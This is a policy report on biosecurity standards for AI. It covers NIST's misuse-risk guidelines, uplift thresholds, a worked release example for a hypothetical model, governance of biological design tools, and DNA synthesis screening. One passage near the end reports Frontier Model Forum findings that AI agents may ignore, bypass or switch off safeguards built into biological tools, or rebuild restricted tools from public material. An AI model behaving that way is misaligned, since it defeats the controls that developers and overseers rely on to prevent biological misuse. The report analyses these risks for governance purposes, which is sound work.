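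An appendix applies the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse. It separates states from three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised group with some money and perhaps access to facilities, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone person or small group with little expertise. It also lists three kinds of barrier that a model might lower: technical barriers, such as the practical skill people usually learn in a laboratory; operational barriers, such as equipment and suppliers' checks on customers; and motivational barriers, such as the belief that the task is too hard. NIST warns that overcoming one kind may achieve little if another remains. A developer should therefore not treat a high score on laboratory questions as proof that an attack would succeed.

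The appendix then sorts model abilities by how much legitimate use they have, which suggests who should get access:

| Group | Example | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | Reviewing scientific literature | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Troubleshooting laboratory work | Proof of affiliation with an institution, and closer monitoring |
| Predominantly harmful | Helping someone evade security controls | Very restricted access, with continuous monitoring |

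However, neither the main text nor this appendix contains a numerical threshold, so the developer still sets its own risk tolerance, as it would under ISO/IEC 23894. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) listed risk thresholds first among five changes it requested. The guidelines also exclude smaller specialised models. Their main text excludes accidents, so they cover biosecurity much more than biosafety.

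NIST seems to have shelved its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) without finishing, replacing or formally withdrawing them. It released this second draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. The executive order behind the draft was revoked in January 2025, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), though the draft also cited an act of Congress and a presidential memorandum. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* (2025), shows NIST still processing the comments.

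NIST's (2026) March overview of its AI work lists AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not 800-1. The three listed documents cover benchmark tests, statistics and monitoring after release, so they overlap with the fourth and sixth objectives but do not cover the decision to release a model. CAISI still tests models for biological and chemical capabilities, but the US government has let its guidance on using the results lapse.

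### The Berkeley profile

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Berkeley, fills part of the gap. It adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of large general-purpose models. A profile in this sense is a selection of practices for one technology. This one covers many risks, from discrimination to loss of control, and includes help with biological weapons among the misuses a developer should foresee.

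Its main advance is a list of nine high-priority steps that its users should treat as the minimum. Developers should set risk-tolerance thresholds and check the other steps whenever they make a "go/no-go" decision, including before major investments in development. They should also keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure, which matters for biology because they could otherwise assume a danger is absent when no test for it exists. Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's advice that, where catastrophic risks are present, developers should safely stop development and deployment until they can manage those risks.

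The profile comes closer than AI 800-1 to a rule for stopping. An auditor could check whether a developer had set a threshold and applied it, but the developer still chooses the threshold.

### What a biosecurity clause would require

Between them, these texts contain most of the parts of a clause on biological misuse. It would need six.

1. **Threat model.** The clause has to name an attacker, the step the model might help with and the harm that could follow. Zhang proposes describing attackers by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, show how precise this can be. Their biology participants had completed at least one relevant college course but no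 biology degree, and the harm in question was an attack with at least 100 casualties. A clause would need a second profile for trained scientists, whom a model helps in other ways.
2. **Threshold.** This needs a measure, a number and a baseline. Gupta and colleagues call uplift material if it is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level and amounts to at least 10 per cent of the scale. On an 11-point scale, that is one point. The improvement has to appear both when people write a plan with the model from the start and when they use it to revise an existing plan.
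3. **Evaluation.** The clause has to say which tests count, what tools the model gets, how many people take part and who marks the results. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to realistic ones if the results are worrying or unclear.
4. **Matching safeguards.** Each level of capability needs a minimum level of protection. NIST's access groups are a start, but a clause would also have to say how well the safeguards must resist attack.
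5. **Decision rule.** The clause has to state which results allow a release, which require a limited release and which require the developer to hold the model. It should also settle what happens when tests disagree. NIST advises developers to err on the side of caution.
6. **Review after release.** New tools, newly discovered attacks, theft of the weights or an incident should each trigger a fresh assessment. For an open-weight model, the review can only improve the next release.

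Gupta and colleagues have tried most of this list. They had 527 people write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. The model gave no material uplift in biology, although experts rated 19 per cent of the biology material at least equal to expert instruction. It exceeded the threshold for radiological threats, but no longer did so after Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test.

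That is good evidence that a developer can commit itself to a threshold and act on the result, but weaker evidence that the threshold is strict enough. The study treats an effect as immaterial unless it is statistically significant, and small studies often miss real effects. In biology, it compared 49 people who used the model from the start with 90 who did not. The effects there were the weakest of the four fields, so the conclusion may well be right, but a standard with the same rule would reward developers for running small trials. In AI 800-1, NIST instead recommends that a study be large enough to rule out a worrying effect.

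### An example: releasing the service but not the weights

Suppose that Larch now has to follow a standard with all six parts. The threat model is a lone person with no laboratory training, $5,000 and six months, who wants help when procedures fail. The harm is an outbreak. The evaluation uses harmless tasks that need similar skills, and each participant attempts one. The baseline is an internet search without AI.

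The threshold is a gain of 10 percentage points. If Larch cannot rule out a larger gain, it must add safeguards and test again. It can then release the model only if the second test rules out a gain of more than 8 points, which leaves a 2-point margin for tricks that attackers discover later. A test rules out a gain above the limit if the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true gains compatible with the result, is below that limit.

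| Trial | People per group | Success without the model | Success with the model | Gain in points (95% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 200 | 20% | 35% | 15 (6.4 to 23.6) | Add safeguards |
| With safeguards | 100 | 20% | 22% | 2 (−9.3 to 13.3) | Hold |
| With safeguards, repeated | 400 | 20% | 22% | 2 (−3.6 to 7.6) | Meets the limit |

A rule based on statistical significance would have cleared the model after the second trial, because a gain of 2 points in groups of 100 could easily be due to chance. Under this standard, Larch has to hold the model because the true gain could be as high as 13.3 points. The third trial shows the same gain but is large enough to rule out a gain of more than 7.6 points.

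The standard also requires a test by skilled attackers, because novices in a trial may not know ways around the safeguards that later spread online. The 30 people on Larch's red team each spend 40 hours trying to get past the safeguards, and none succeeds, so Larch can release the model as a chat service. It cannot publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards, and the 15-point gain from the first trial would then apply.

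Six months later, Larch wants to connect the model to a biological design tool. This triggers a review, and Larch has to repeat the tests before making the connection.

The fixed baseline makes this outcome possible, but it can also be criticised. Measured against the older free model, withholding the weights denies novices only 4 points, so NIST's emphasis on added risk would favour releasing them. The Frontier Model Forum recognises the danger of a moving baseline but warns that one tied to a past year may become too rigid. A standard could require developers to report both figures, but it would still have to specify which one to base the decision on.

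### Objections and replies

Larch's limit of 10 points is invented, but a real standard might not have a much better basis for its number. Gupta and colleagues set some of their cut-offs in discussion with experts, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers still have to judge what "significant" means. As long as no one can convert a test score into a likelihood of harm, critics can call any number arbitrary.

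Supporters reply that an arbitrary number is still useful if everyone uses the same one, because outsiders could compare models and the committee could revise the number as evidence accumulated. A shared number works well as a threshold for more testing or stronger safeguards, which is how the Forum recommends using it. It works less well for the final decision to release a model, where a limit that is too high could permit a disaster and one that is too low could block useful research for no benefit.

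Tests may also stop producing clear results. Zhang reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and that the company expected clear results to become harder to get. A standard that made developers withhold every model whose danger they could not rule out might eventually stop all frontier releases. Larch avoided this because its safeguards reduced the measured gain, so the rule's reliability depends on how well those safeguards are tested.

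Cost is a more practical objection. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, and experts graded each plan at least four times. Larch needed 800 people for its final trial alone. *Securing AI Agents* (2026), a Technology Policy Institute paper on security standards, warns that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms.

A standard can spare most small firms by applying only to models with dangerous capabilities. Under AI 800-1, a developer could compare its model with one that others have studied closely, and skip the expensive trials if its own is clearly weaker. But an exemption based on company size would be a mistake, because a small developer that publishes the weights of a near-frontier model can create more risk than a large one that runs the same model as a service. Governments could pay for shared trials if the cost would otherwise keep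 small developers from testing.

The last objection is that industry would write the standard it has to meet. Developers have the most expertise, but they also stand to gain the most from a lenient baseline. Companies can influence government guidelines too. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft of AI 800-1.

Supporters point out that INCITS is open to critics as well as companies, and that nobody can write a workable test without the people who build the models. Both points are fair, but openness doesn't ensure that biologists and public health officials take part. The standard itself could offer firmer protection by requiring testers who are independent of the developer and by taking its threat models from government agencies, which NIST considers better informed about attackers. The committee could also publish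 its reasons for choosing the baseline and the threshold, so that outsiders could challenge them.

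## The case for a separate standard for biological design tools

A standard for frontier models, such as the INCITS project, would not cover most biological design tools. Supporters of a separate standard consider this a serious gap, because a design tool can propose a protein or a genome that nobody has made before. A trained team could misuse such a tool to help make a pathogen more dangerous than the natural version.

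Rules for language models are also written for a large company that trains an expensive model, runs it as a service and can refuse requests. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) pointed out that design tools need much less computing power and that their developers often release them openly. Once a tool has been released this way, nobody can recall it. Export controls on chips also do little to restrict a model that a university can train on modest hardware.

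*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2025) notes that the 2023 US executive order that led to AI 800-1 set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models. According to *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield et al.), the threshold was 10²³ computing operations, and some genome models exceeded it before the order was revoked. The same paper adds that the EU's AI Act exempts models used only for scientific research, which is the purpose of many university tools.

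Aharony (2026) observes in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* that larger biological models do not consistently outperform smaller ones, so a computing threshold could miss dangerous tools.

### How many tools there are, and how many have safeguards

The count of 1,107 tools in 76 countries comes from the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, has published a newer census, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. It lists 1,196 models released since September 2024, including a small number of frontier language models. Epoch AI's staff collected about 34,000 candidate papers, filtered them with language models and checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. The census misses tools that drug companies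 keep private.

Universities built most of the models. Most models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. The largest training runs for specialised biological models used about a hundredth as much computing power as those for frontier models. Developers published the code needed to run 58 per cent of the models, the training data for 46 per cent and the weights for 23 per cent. Only 3.8 per cent are available solely through a hosted service, where the developer keeps control of the model.

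Epoch AI found a documented safeguard for 3.2 per cent of all the models. The share was 95 per cent among frontier language models and 1.4 per cent, or about 17 models, among specialised ones. Developers documented a pre-release risk assessment for 2.5 per cent of all the models, most of which were frontier language models.

These figures don't mean that nearly all design tools are dangerously exposed. A model that predicts whether a drug will bind to a human protein may need no safeguard at all. More worrying, the Global Risk Index found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it is to obtain, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers had apparently not restricted the riskier tools more than the others.

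Judging by the census, a standard could have the most effect if it covered the few base models that many other tools build on. About one model in five is an adaptation of an existing one, and 58 of them build on ESM-2, a family of protein language models. Requirements for base models could influence these later tools only if they applied before the weights were released, and ESM-2's weights are already out.

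### Grading the tools

A standard would need a way to grade these tools, because treating them all alike would burden hundreds of harmless ones. The Global Risk Index is the most developed attempt. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogens' properties, searched for tools in each and selected 57 of the most advanced. The team mapped where these tools could contribute to a chain of steps leading to harm. It then assessed each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the results in a composite score. Zakaria puts the total number of tools at 1,131, slightly more than the figure Chan and colleagues cite.

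RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* used the score to sort the 57 tools into three groups. It rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need individual follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The widely quoted finding that 61.5 per cent of the potentially dangerous tools are fully open-source therefore refers to 8 of the 13 Red tools.

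The index is a sensible way to choose tools for closer testing, which is how Zakaria presents it, but it would be a weak basis for binding duties. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which 57 tools the team assessed. Outsiders therefore cannot check the grades, although a public list of the 13 "Red" tools would also help criminals find them. Availability counts towards the score, so a tool's grade could change when its developer publishes the weights, even if its abilities do not. A standard would have to grade each tool according to how its developer plans to release it.

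The index also reflects one point in time, and most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the team did its research. RAND is now building an observatory to assess new tools as they appear and a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own models. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate.

RAND's risk-scoring method of February 2026 is narrower. It has two axes and considers five viral functions and the user's skill, according to Think Tank Weekly's *Developing a risk scoring tool for artificial intelligence enabled biological design*. Considering skill is an improvement on grading the tool alone, because a program that requires expert input may be useless to a novice but save a virologist a lot of work. However, a method built around viruses cannot grade tools that design toxins, so a general standard would need an equivalent method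 for those.

*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026), written for RAND, identifies hazardous capabilities and proposes "if-then" rules that set a risk threshold for each and link it to a policy response. The rules are a plan for policymakers and developers, not a ranking of existing tools. In an invented example of such a rule, if more than a set share of a model's designs for a harmless virus work in the laboratory, then the developer may host the model but not publish its weights.

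Many specialists support the idea. Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly favoured linking concrete triggers to responses agreed in advance. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) recommended that US agencies also watch for new datasets, because a model cannot acquire some abilities until suitable data exist.

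If-then rules are closer to a usable standard than either scoring method, because they specify what a developer must do about a bad result. But they work only if someone tests the tools often enough to notice when one crosses a threshold, and hardly anyone does.

### Controlling the training data

A standard could begin with a model's training data. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, suggests leaving out data on viruses and toxins so that a tool is less able to produce dangerous designs. Epoch AI's percentages imply that about six specialised models filter their data this way, including Evo 2 and the open version of EvolutionaryScale's protein model, ESM3.

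In the best-documented trial of data filtering, the developers of Evo 2 left out data from human viruses. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later trained the model on such data and gave it a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants of the COVID-19 virus. Filtering thus makes misuse harder for people who lack the data or skill to retrain a model, but it does not stop a capable team.

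Leaving out virus data may not even stop the original model from learning about human viruses. Biological sequences share a common ancestry, so a model might learn something about these viruses from quite different organisms. Aharony notes that nobody knows how large this effect is and that experiments could settle it. If it is large, a standard that relied on leaving out virus data would achieve little.

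Controls on new data look more promising. Public sequences are already on too many computers to withdraw, but a laboratory that produces new measurements on a dangerous pathogen can still decide who receives them. Epoch AI considers data a tighter constraint on progress than computing power. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, an NTI paper (Carter and Butchello, 2026), treats new experimental data as a reason to place a tool at a higher risk level. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, provides a precedent by requiring users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Epoch AI counts 38 models trained on GISAID data.

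Any such control would also hinder medical research. Chan and colleagues note that during the pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how the virus would evolve and to speed up work on vaccines. A standard could let developers use sensitive data for such work if they accept stricter limits on who can use the finished tool.

### Evaluation before release

Pannu and colleagues recommend testing models before release, starting with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. They prefer to test for abilities rather than check a model against a list of dangerous pathogens. Lists make clear rules, but they cannot cover in advance the new traits that researchers can now create by combining parts of different organisms.

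The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) explains in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that red teaming suits design tools less well than chat models. Checking whether a tool can design a harmful new virus would mean making the virus and measuring its virulence, which would be costly and dangerous. GovAI suggests that governments instead regularly review the scientific literature for evidence of dangerous abilities.

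A literature review costs little, but it covers only what someone has already tested and published. Tests on harmless substitutes for human pathogens could supply some of the missing evidence. In one experiment, researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Aharony reports that 16 of the 285 designs they synthesised worked, or about 6 per cent. The experiment directly measured whether a tool can design a working virus, without using a human pathogen. But a committee would still have to decide how far success with bacteriophages predicts success with viruses that infect people, and few university groups could afford to synthesise hundreds of genomes each time they release a tool.

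Very few developers of biological design tools test them for risk. In Epoch AI's census, 2.3 per cent of models had risk-related evaluations, and 68 per cent of those were frontier language models, which leaves about nine models of other kinds. But more than 100 scientists, many of them developers, have signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release. According to Aharony, NTI and Concordia AI recently set up a working group on how to run such evaluations.

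### Built-in safeguards

Developers can build in software that compares a user's request or the resulting design with known sequences of concern, and watermarks that can help investigators trace a design to the model that produced it. Users who have the complete model can remove these safeguards, so requiring them would have the most effect on hosted tools, which are a small minority of biological design tools.

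Epoch AI's census found roughly 17 specialised models with safeguards. Of these, 65 per cent rely on further training to make the model safer, and only one (6 per cent) filters requests or outputs during use. Epoch AI did not assess whether any of these measures work, so a standard that required only "a safeguard" could certify measures that nobody has tested.

Some features could help even if users can remove them. Jaime M. Yassif of NTI describes a new metadata standard under which a design would include information about its intended function for the companies that make DNA to order. Honest users would have little reason to delete this information, and a company could look more closely at an unusual sequence that arrived without it. Companies would still need synthesis screening, because a criminal could attach false information.

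### Managed access

Managed access means that developers give a tool only to people they have checked. Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels and distinguish between downloading the full model and using it through a hosted service.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
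| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | The same, if they also have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | The same, if a specific project requires it | The same, if they also have a reason to use it |

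To accept someone as a legitimate user, the developer would check an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. At the next step, it would verify the person's identity more thoroughly, such as by video call, and look for publications or other links to science. For the most sensitive access, it would also check the project, perhaps by looking at a grant or contacting a colleague. DNA suppliers often go further for high-risk orders and ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

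Under this proposal, only tools at level 1 could be fully open, so developers would have to stop publishing the weights of broad protein and genome models. Carter and Butchello present their levels as a starting point, and their examples leave room for disagreement. A broad genome model is at level 2 before anyone has tested its designs, but it might belong at a higher level once laboratory work shows that its designs work. A standard would have to require developers to regrade their tools when new results appear, even though people may already have copies.

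Some developers already use a form of managed access. Google DeepMind lets anyone use AlphaFold 3 through a server but reserves the weights for academic and other non-commercial users. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 as a hosted service and has openly released a smaller version. Microsoft and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, adopted tiered access for data and software from a study of weaknesses in synthesis screening. These examples show that managed access is workable for well-resourced organisations, and that a leading journal, *Science*, will publish research even when access to some of its materials is restricted.

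Small groups find managed access harder to provide. Carter and Butchello interviewed developers and funders in six organisations that had introduced or considered it. US national laboratories had the computers, lawyers and staff they needed, while smaller organisations worried about hosting and legal fees. None of the six cases includes evidence on whether the restrictions prevented misuse.

Suppose a university group has built a level 3 tool and receives 400 requests a year to use it. If checking each person before a download takes half an hour, the group needs 200 hours a year, or five working weeks. If everyone uses a hosted version instead and a simpler check takes five minutes, the total falls to about 33 hours, but the group has to pay for servers and monitoring. The student who built the tool may also graduate, leaving nobody to do the checks.

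*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that developers rely on research institutions, which already vet their staff and review the safety of their projects. Most designs have no practical effect until someone tests them in a laboratory, so legitimate users are usually affiliated with an institution. Relying on institutions would save developers a lot of work, but it would give little protection against a malicious insider. It could also exclude independent researchers and people at new or poorly funded institutions. Carter and Butchello therefore want flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to judge each application.

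Shared platforms would address the costs more directly, because a funder could host many tools and check each user once. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to such a platform for its own tools, and NTI plans to demonstrate another. A standard could let small developers meet the access requirements by hosting their models on an approved platform.

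### A published biosecurity statement

The least burdensome requirement would be a short public statement with each tool. It could give the tool's intended use, the developer's risk grade and the reasons for it, the sensitive data left out, the tests done and the conditions of access. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* already has a template for some of this, with fields for the type of tool, whether users must prove their identity, and whether the weights and code are public.

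A statement would make the developer consider misuse before release, and funders and journals could ask for it. However, it does not make a tool safer, and a developer could fill it in carelessly. It could apply even to the lowest-risk tools, where one sentence might be enough. Developers of riskier tools would need to withhold some test results, since a detailed account of what a tool does well could help someone misuse it.

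### Johns Hopkins's request and the problem of AI agents

Some biosecurity specialists would rather extend the guidance for frontier models than write a separate standard. In March 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* asked NIST to apply AI 800-1 to the largest and most capable biological models and to give them their own section, or at least mark which practices suit them. The Center pointed out that the draft was inconsistent, because its appendix on biology named new biological agents as an important threat while the guidelines were written around language models, which are less likely than biological models to produce such agents.

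The Center also wanted NIST to discuss accidents more prominently and to discourage developers from testing models on real dangerous pathogens. Even if NIST had finished the draft and accepted every request, the guidelines would have covered only large models, so they would have missed many small tools that people adapt for a single pathogen or task.

The Center's request that NIST emphasise tests of whether language models can help people misuse biological models has become more urgent. Design tools have been awkward to use, which has given some accidental protection against misuse. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum in July, explains that users often have to choose the right tool, work from a command line, prepare the inputs, write scripts and interpret technical results. An AI agent can take over much of this work. The Forum cites a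 RAND assessment from June 2026 in which agents could already do the initial work of selecting and operating several biological tools.

Agents can be just as helpful in legitimate research. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of several agents that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. The same assistance could reduce the skill needed for misuse. The Forum also expects agents to help experts by combining several tools to produce designs that would be hard to achieve with any one tool.

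AI agents could weaken two of the measures that a standard for tools might require. If a developer restricts access to its tool, an agent might reconstruct part of it from published papers, public data and open-source code. The Forum says recent experimental work suggests that agents may also ignore, bypass or switch off safeguards built into a tool. The Forum concludes that developers need to coordinate protection across the general-purpose model, the software around it and the biological tool. For higher-risk work, this could include extra authorisation, logs and human review. Monitoring would have to follow a series of actions, because each request may look harmless on its own.

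The Forum calls its findings preliminary, and much of the brief describes what agents may do in the future. Still, standards for the two kinds of model would have to be compatible. Before Larch connected its model to a design tool, it would need to know the tool's risk grade and capabilities. The tool's developer could supply this information, and Larch would be responsible for testing the combination. But if someone runs an open-weight agent with an open-source tool, no company is in a position to supply the information or test the combination.

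### Objections from scientists

Many scientists regard openness as part of the scientific method. Other researchers need the code, data and weights to reproduce a result or improve on it. Carter and Butchello report that most journals and many funders require authors to share them. One national laboratory that restricted an epidemic model found few journals willing to publish work based on it. Some scientists may also be reluctant to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

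Critics also ask what harm a separate standard would prevent. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that AI tools could not design a new virus capable of causing a pandemic, because too little is known about what makes viruses virulent and transmissible. The bacteriophage experiment has since shown that AI can design complete, working viral genomes. But as of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which researchers had used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed that it worked. *AI and Biorisk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that a design is only a digital prediction and causes no physical harm by itself. On that view, governments should strengthen existing oversight of laboratories and materials. Peppin and colleagues want more precise accounts of how AI would lead to physical harm, and better experiments, before policymakers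 rely on current assessments.

Supporters of a standard reply that most tools would remain open and that hosting can widen access. A biologist who cannot program or afford the computing power gets little from published weights but could use a website. Journals could give reviewers confidential access to the full model. Evidence is lacking, but few people have looked for it, and developers cannot take back an open tool if someone finds it later.

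The last point justifies testing the most capable tools before release and is a good reason to require a statement from everyone, but it is a weaker argument for restricting whole classes of tools now. Restrictions would certainly burden researchers, while their benefit depends on abilities that nobody has measured well. A committee could start with statements and evaluations, and require managed access only for tools that cross a threshold.

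A standard for design tools might also become outdated quickly. Aharony thinks general-purpose models may learn to reason about biological sequences as well as they do about text, in which case specialised tools would matter much less. A committee could address this by defining the standard's scope by what a system can do with biological sequences, regardless of its training data. The standard would then also cover a general-purpose model that acquired the same abilities.

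## The case for putting the binding standard on DNA synthesis and laboratories

A standard for design tools would do little about the open-source tools that people have already downloaded. Some biosecurity specialists would therefore put the binding rules on the later step of turning a design into physical material. A file containing a genome cannot infect anyone, so someone who wants to misuse it first has to make the DNA. Laboratories usually order DNA from a specialist supplier or make it on a benchtop machine called a synthesiser. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that researchers still regard DNA synthesis as the key chokepoint for stopping misuse.

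Suppliers are also easier to oversee than model users. IBBIS, the international biosecurity organisation, has mapped more than 700 suppliers worldwide. Epoch AI's census lists 1,196 biological models, any of which may have thousands of users. A supplier does not need to know which model a customer used, if any, and its check still applies after a developer has published a model's weights and lost control of them.

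Screening is also easier to test than a model's capabilities. Nobody knows how much a model would have to help novices to be dangerous, but a tester can send a DNA supplier a set of sequences, including some from controlled pathogens, and count how many of those the supplier catches.

Many suppliers want binding rules because careful firms pay for checks that their competitors can skip. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a mandate would let firms compete on equal terms and make screening cheaper through economies of scale. The European Commission similarly argues against relying on national rules, which differ or do not exist.

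### What ISO 20688-2 asks of DNA makers

An international standard already covers part of this. ISO's *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 2* (2024), known as ISO 20688-2, applies to makers of double-stranded DNA up to 10 million base pairs long, enough for a single gene or a whole viral genome. ISO's biotechnology committee, TC 276, wrote it mainly as a quality standard. It requires makers to document how they take orders, assess biosafety and biosecurity risks, make the DNA and check the product. They must also calibrate their instruments, control raw materials and protect customers' data.

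The biosecurity clauses are weaker. Makers "should" screen orders against a list of pathogens and toxins, and "should" have a procedure for checking that customers who order sequences of concern are legitimate. They "can" set up a biorisk management system, a process for controlling accidents and misuse.

Most of the firm requirements apply only after screening flags an order. The maker must then investigate further or refuse the order. If it decides to make DNA from a pathogen or toxin, it must follow guidelines on legitimate use. Evidence of legitimate use may include the customer's institution, research programme or publications. If the pathogen or toxin is regulated, the maker must get a written description of the intended use, check where possible that it fits the customer's activities, and record the result. ISO recommends keeping records of such orders for at least eight years.

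ISO 20688-2 only recommends screening, so a company that screened nothing could still claim to follow the standard if it had some documented process for assessing biosecurity risk. Without screening, it would rarely discover that the stricter duties applied. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) calls ISO 20688-2 the first globally negotiated technical standard to specify requirements for screening, which overstates what the standard requires.

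ISO 20688-2 also leaves out most of what a supplier needs to set up a screening system. It does not specify which database to use, how close a match must be to count, how many dangerous sequences a system may miss or how many harmless orders it may delay. It recommends screening sequences longer than 50 base pairs "or in accordance with regional guidelines", so suppliers in different regions could use different minimum lengths. Its definition of a sequence of concern includes those that "encode for biological functions", which, read literally, describes most ordinary genes.

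### Test sets and shared methods

Much of the missing detail has come from outside ISO. Beal, Carter and colleagues (2022) noted in *Workshop Report* that developers of screening tools had no shared materials or methods for testing them. NIST then built a set of 200-base-pair sequences and sent it to six developers without the answers. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues report that every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97 per cent of the whole set correctly. When a tool disagreed with NIST, it was usually because it used a different definition of a sequence of concern or a different algorithm.

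NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a monthly test that grew out of this work. Suppliers have been able to take it since August 2025 through IBBIS, the US non-profit MITRE or SecureDNA, which provides screening software. Each month's set has 1,000 sequences: 200 that a supplier should flag, 200 that it should let through and 600 that do not count towards the score. To pass, a supplier must flag more than 95 per cent of the sequences of concern and get more than 75 per cent of its answers right overall.

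The overall score matters because a supplier that flagged everything would catch every dangerous sequence but get only half its answers right. The pass mark still allows many false alarms. A supplier that missed 9 sequences of concern and wrongly flagged 90 harmless ones would pass with 301 correct answers out of 400. As of July 2026, the median supplier did much better, catching 96.75 per cent of the sequences of concern and getting 97.88 per cent of its answers right.

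The suppliers that took this test may be better than the rest, and a median does not show how poor the worst ones are. The test also covers only the labelling of sequences, and a correct flag achieves nothing if staff then fill the order without asking questions. NIST saw some of what happens at this later step in 2025, when it placed twelve orders with several suppliers for fragments of viral genomes that it needed for reference materials. Suppliers followed up with NIST first on nine of the orders. They filled the other three without doing so, for reasons that could range from recognising NIST as a legitimate customer to not screening at all.

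IBBIS concentrates more on suppliers that have no screening system yet. It offers them free software called the Common Mechanism, developed with experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America. Zakaria and colleagues, one of whom is from IBBIS, explain that the software is hosted in Switzerland so that it does not look like part of any one country's system. IBBIS also runs a consortium that tries to agree on definitions and minimum expectations for screening.

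### ISO 20688-3 and how a biosecurity standard begins

Suppliers were screening orders long before ISO published a standard for it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, suppliers formed consortia, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. The ISO standard followed in 2024, and its lack of detail has led to a proposal for another.

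In June 2026, ISO registered *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 3* (ISO/PWI 20688-3, 2026) as a preliminary project on screening requirements. It was registered on 17 June in a subcommittee of TC 276. The project is meant to give makers a way to carry out the biosecurity section of ISO 20688-2, and it would also extend to single-stranded DNA, RNA and benchtop machines. Its scope includes the minimum length to screen, customer checks, reporting, record-keeping, how to handle related orders, and screening sequences by what they do as well as by whether they appear on a list.

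The scope is inconsistent about how strict the document would be. It describes the content as "implementation guidance" and "recommended approaches", and it excludes binding control lists and the choice of particular tools or algorithms. But the title refers to requirements, and the scope also states that the standard "requires" makers to screen DNA orders before synthesis. If the final text made screening mandatory with a "shall", it would close the largest gap in ISO 20688-2. If the project produced only guidance, a supplier could still follow both documents without screening.

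ISO's entry for the project does not identify a country or organisation behind it. NIST lists the project as tentative, alongside the two earlier parts of the series, to which NIST contributed. NIST and its partners have also completed a draft guide for suppliers that could serve as a starting point.

The committee has not yet agreed to write a standard, and the project still has to pass through every ISO stage from formal proposal to final ballot. If each stage took as long as the rules allow, the final vote would come in mid-2031, or a year later with an extension. Even after that, suppliers could ignore the standard until a law, a research funder or a customer required it.

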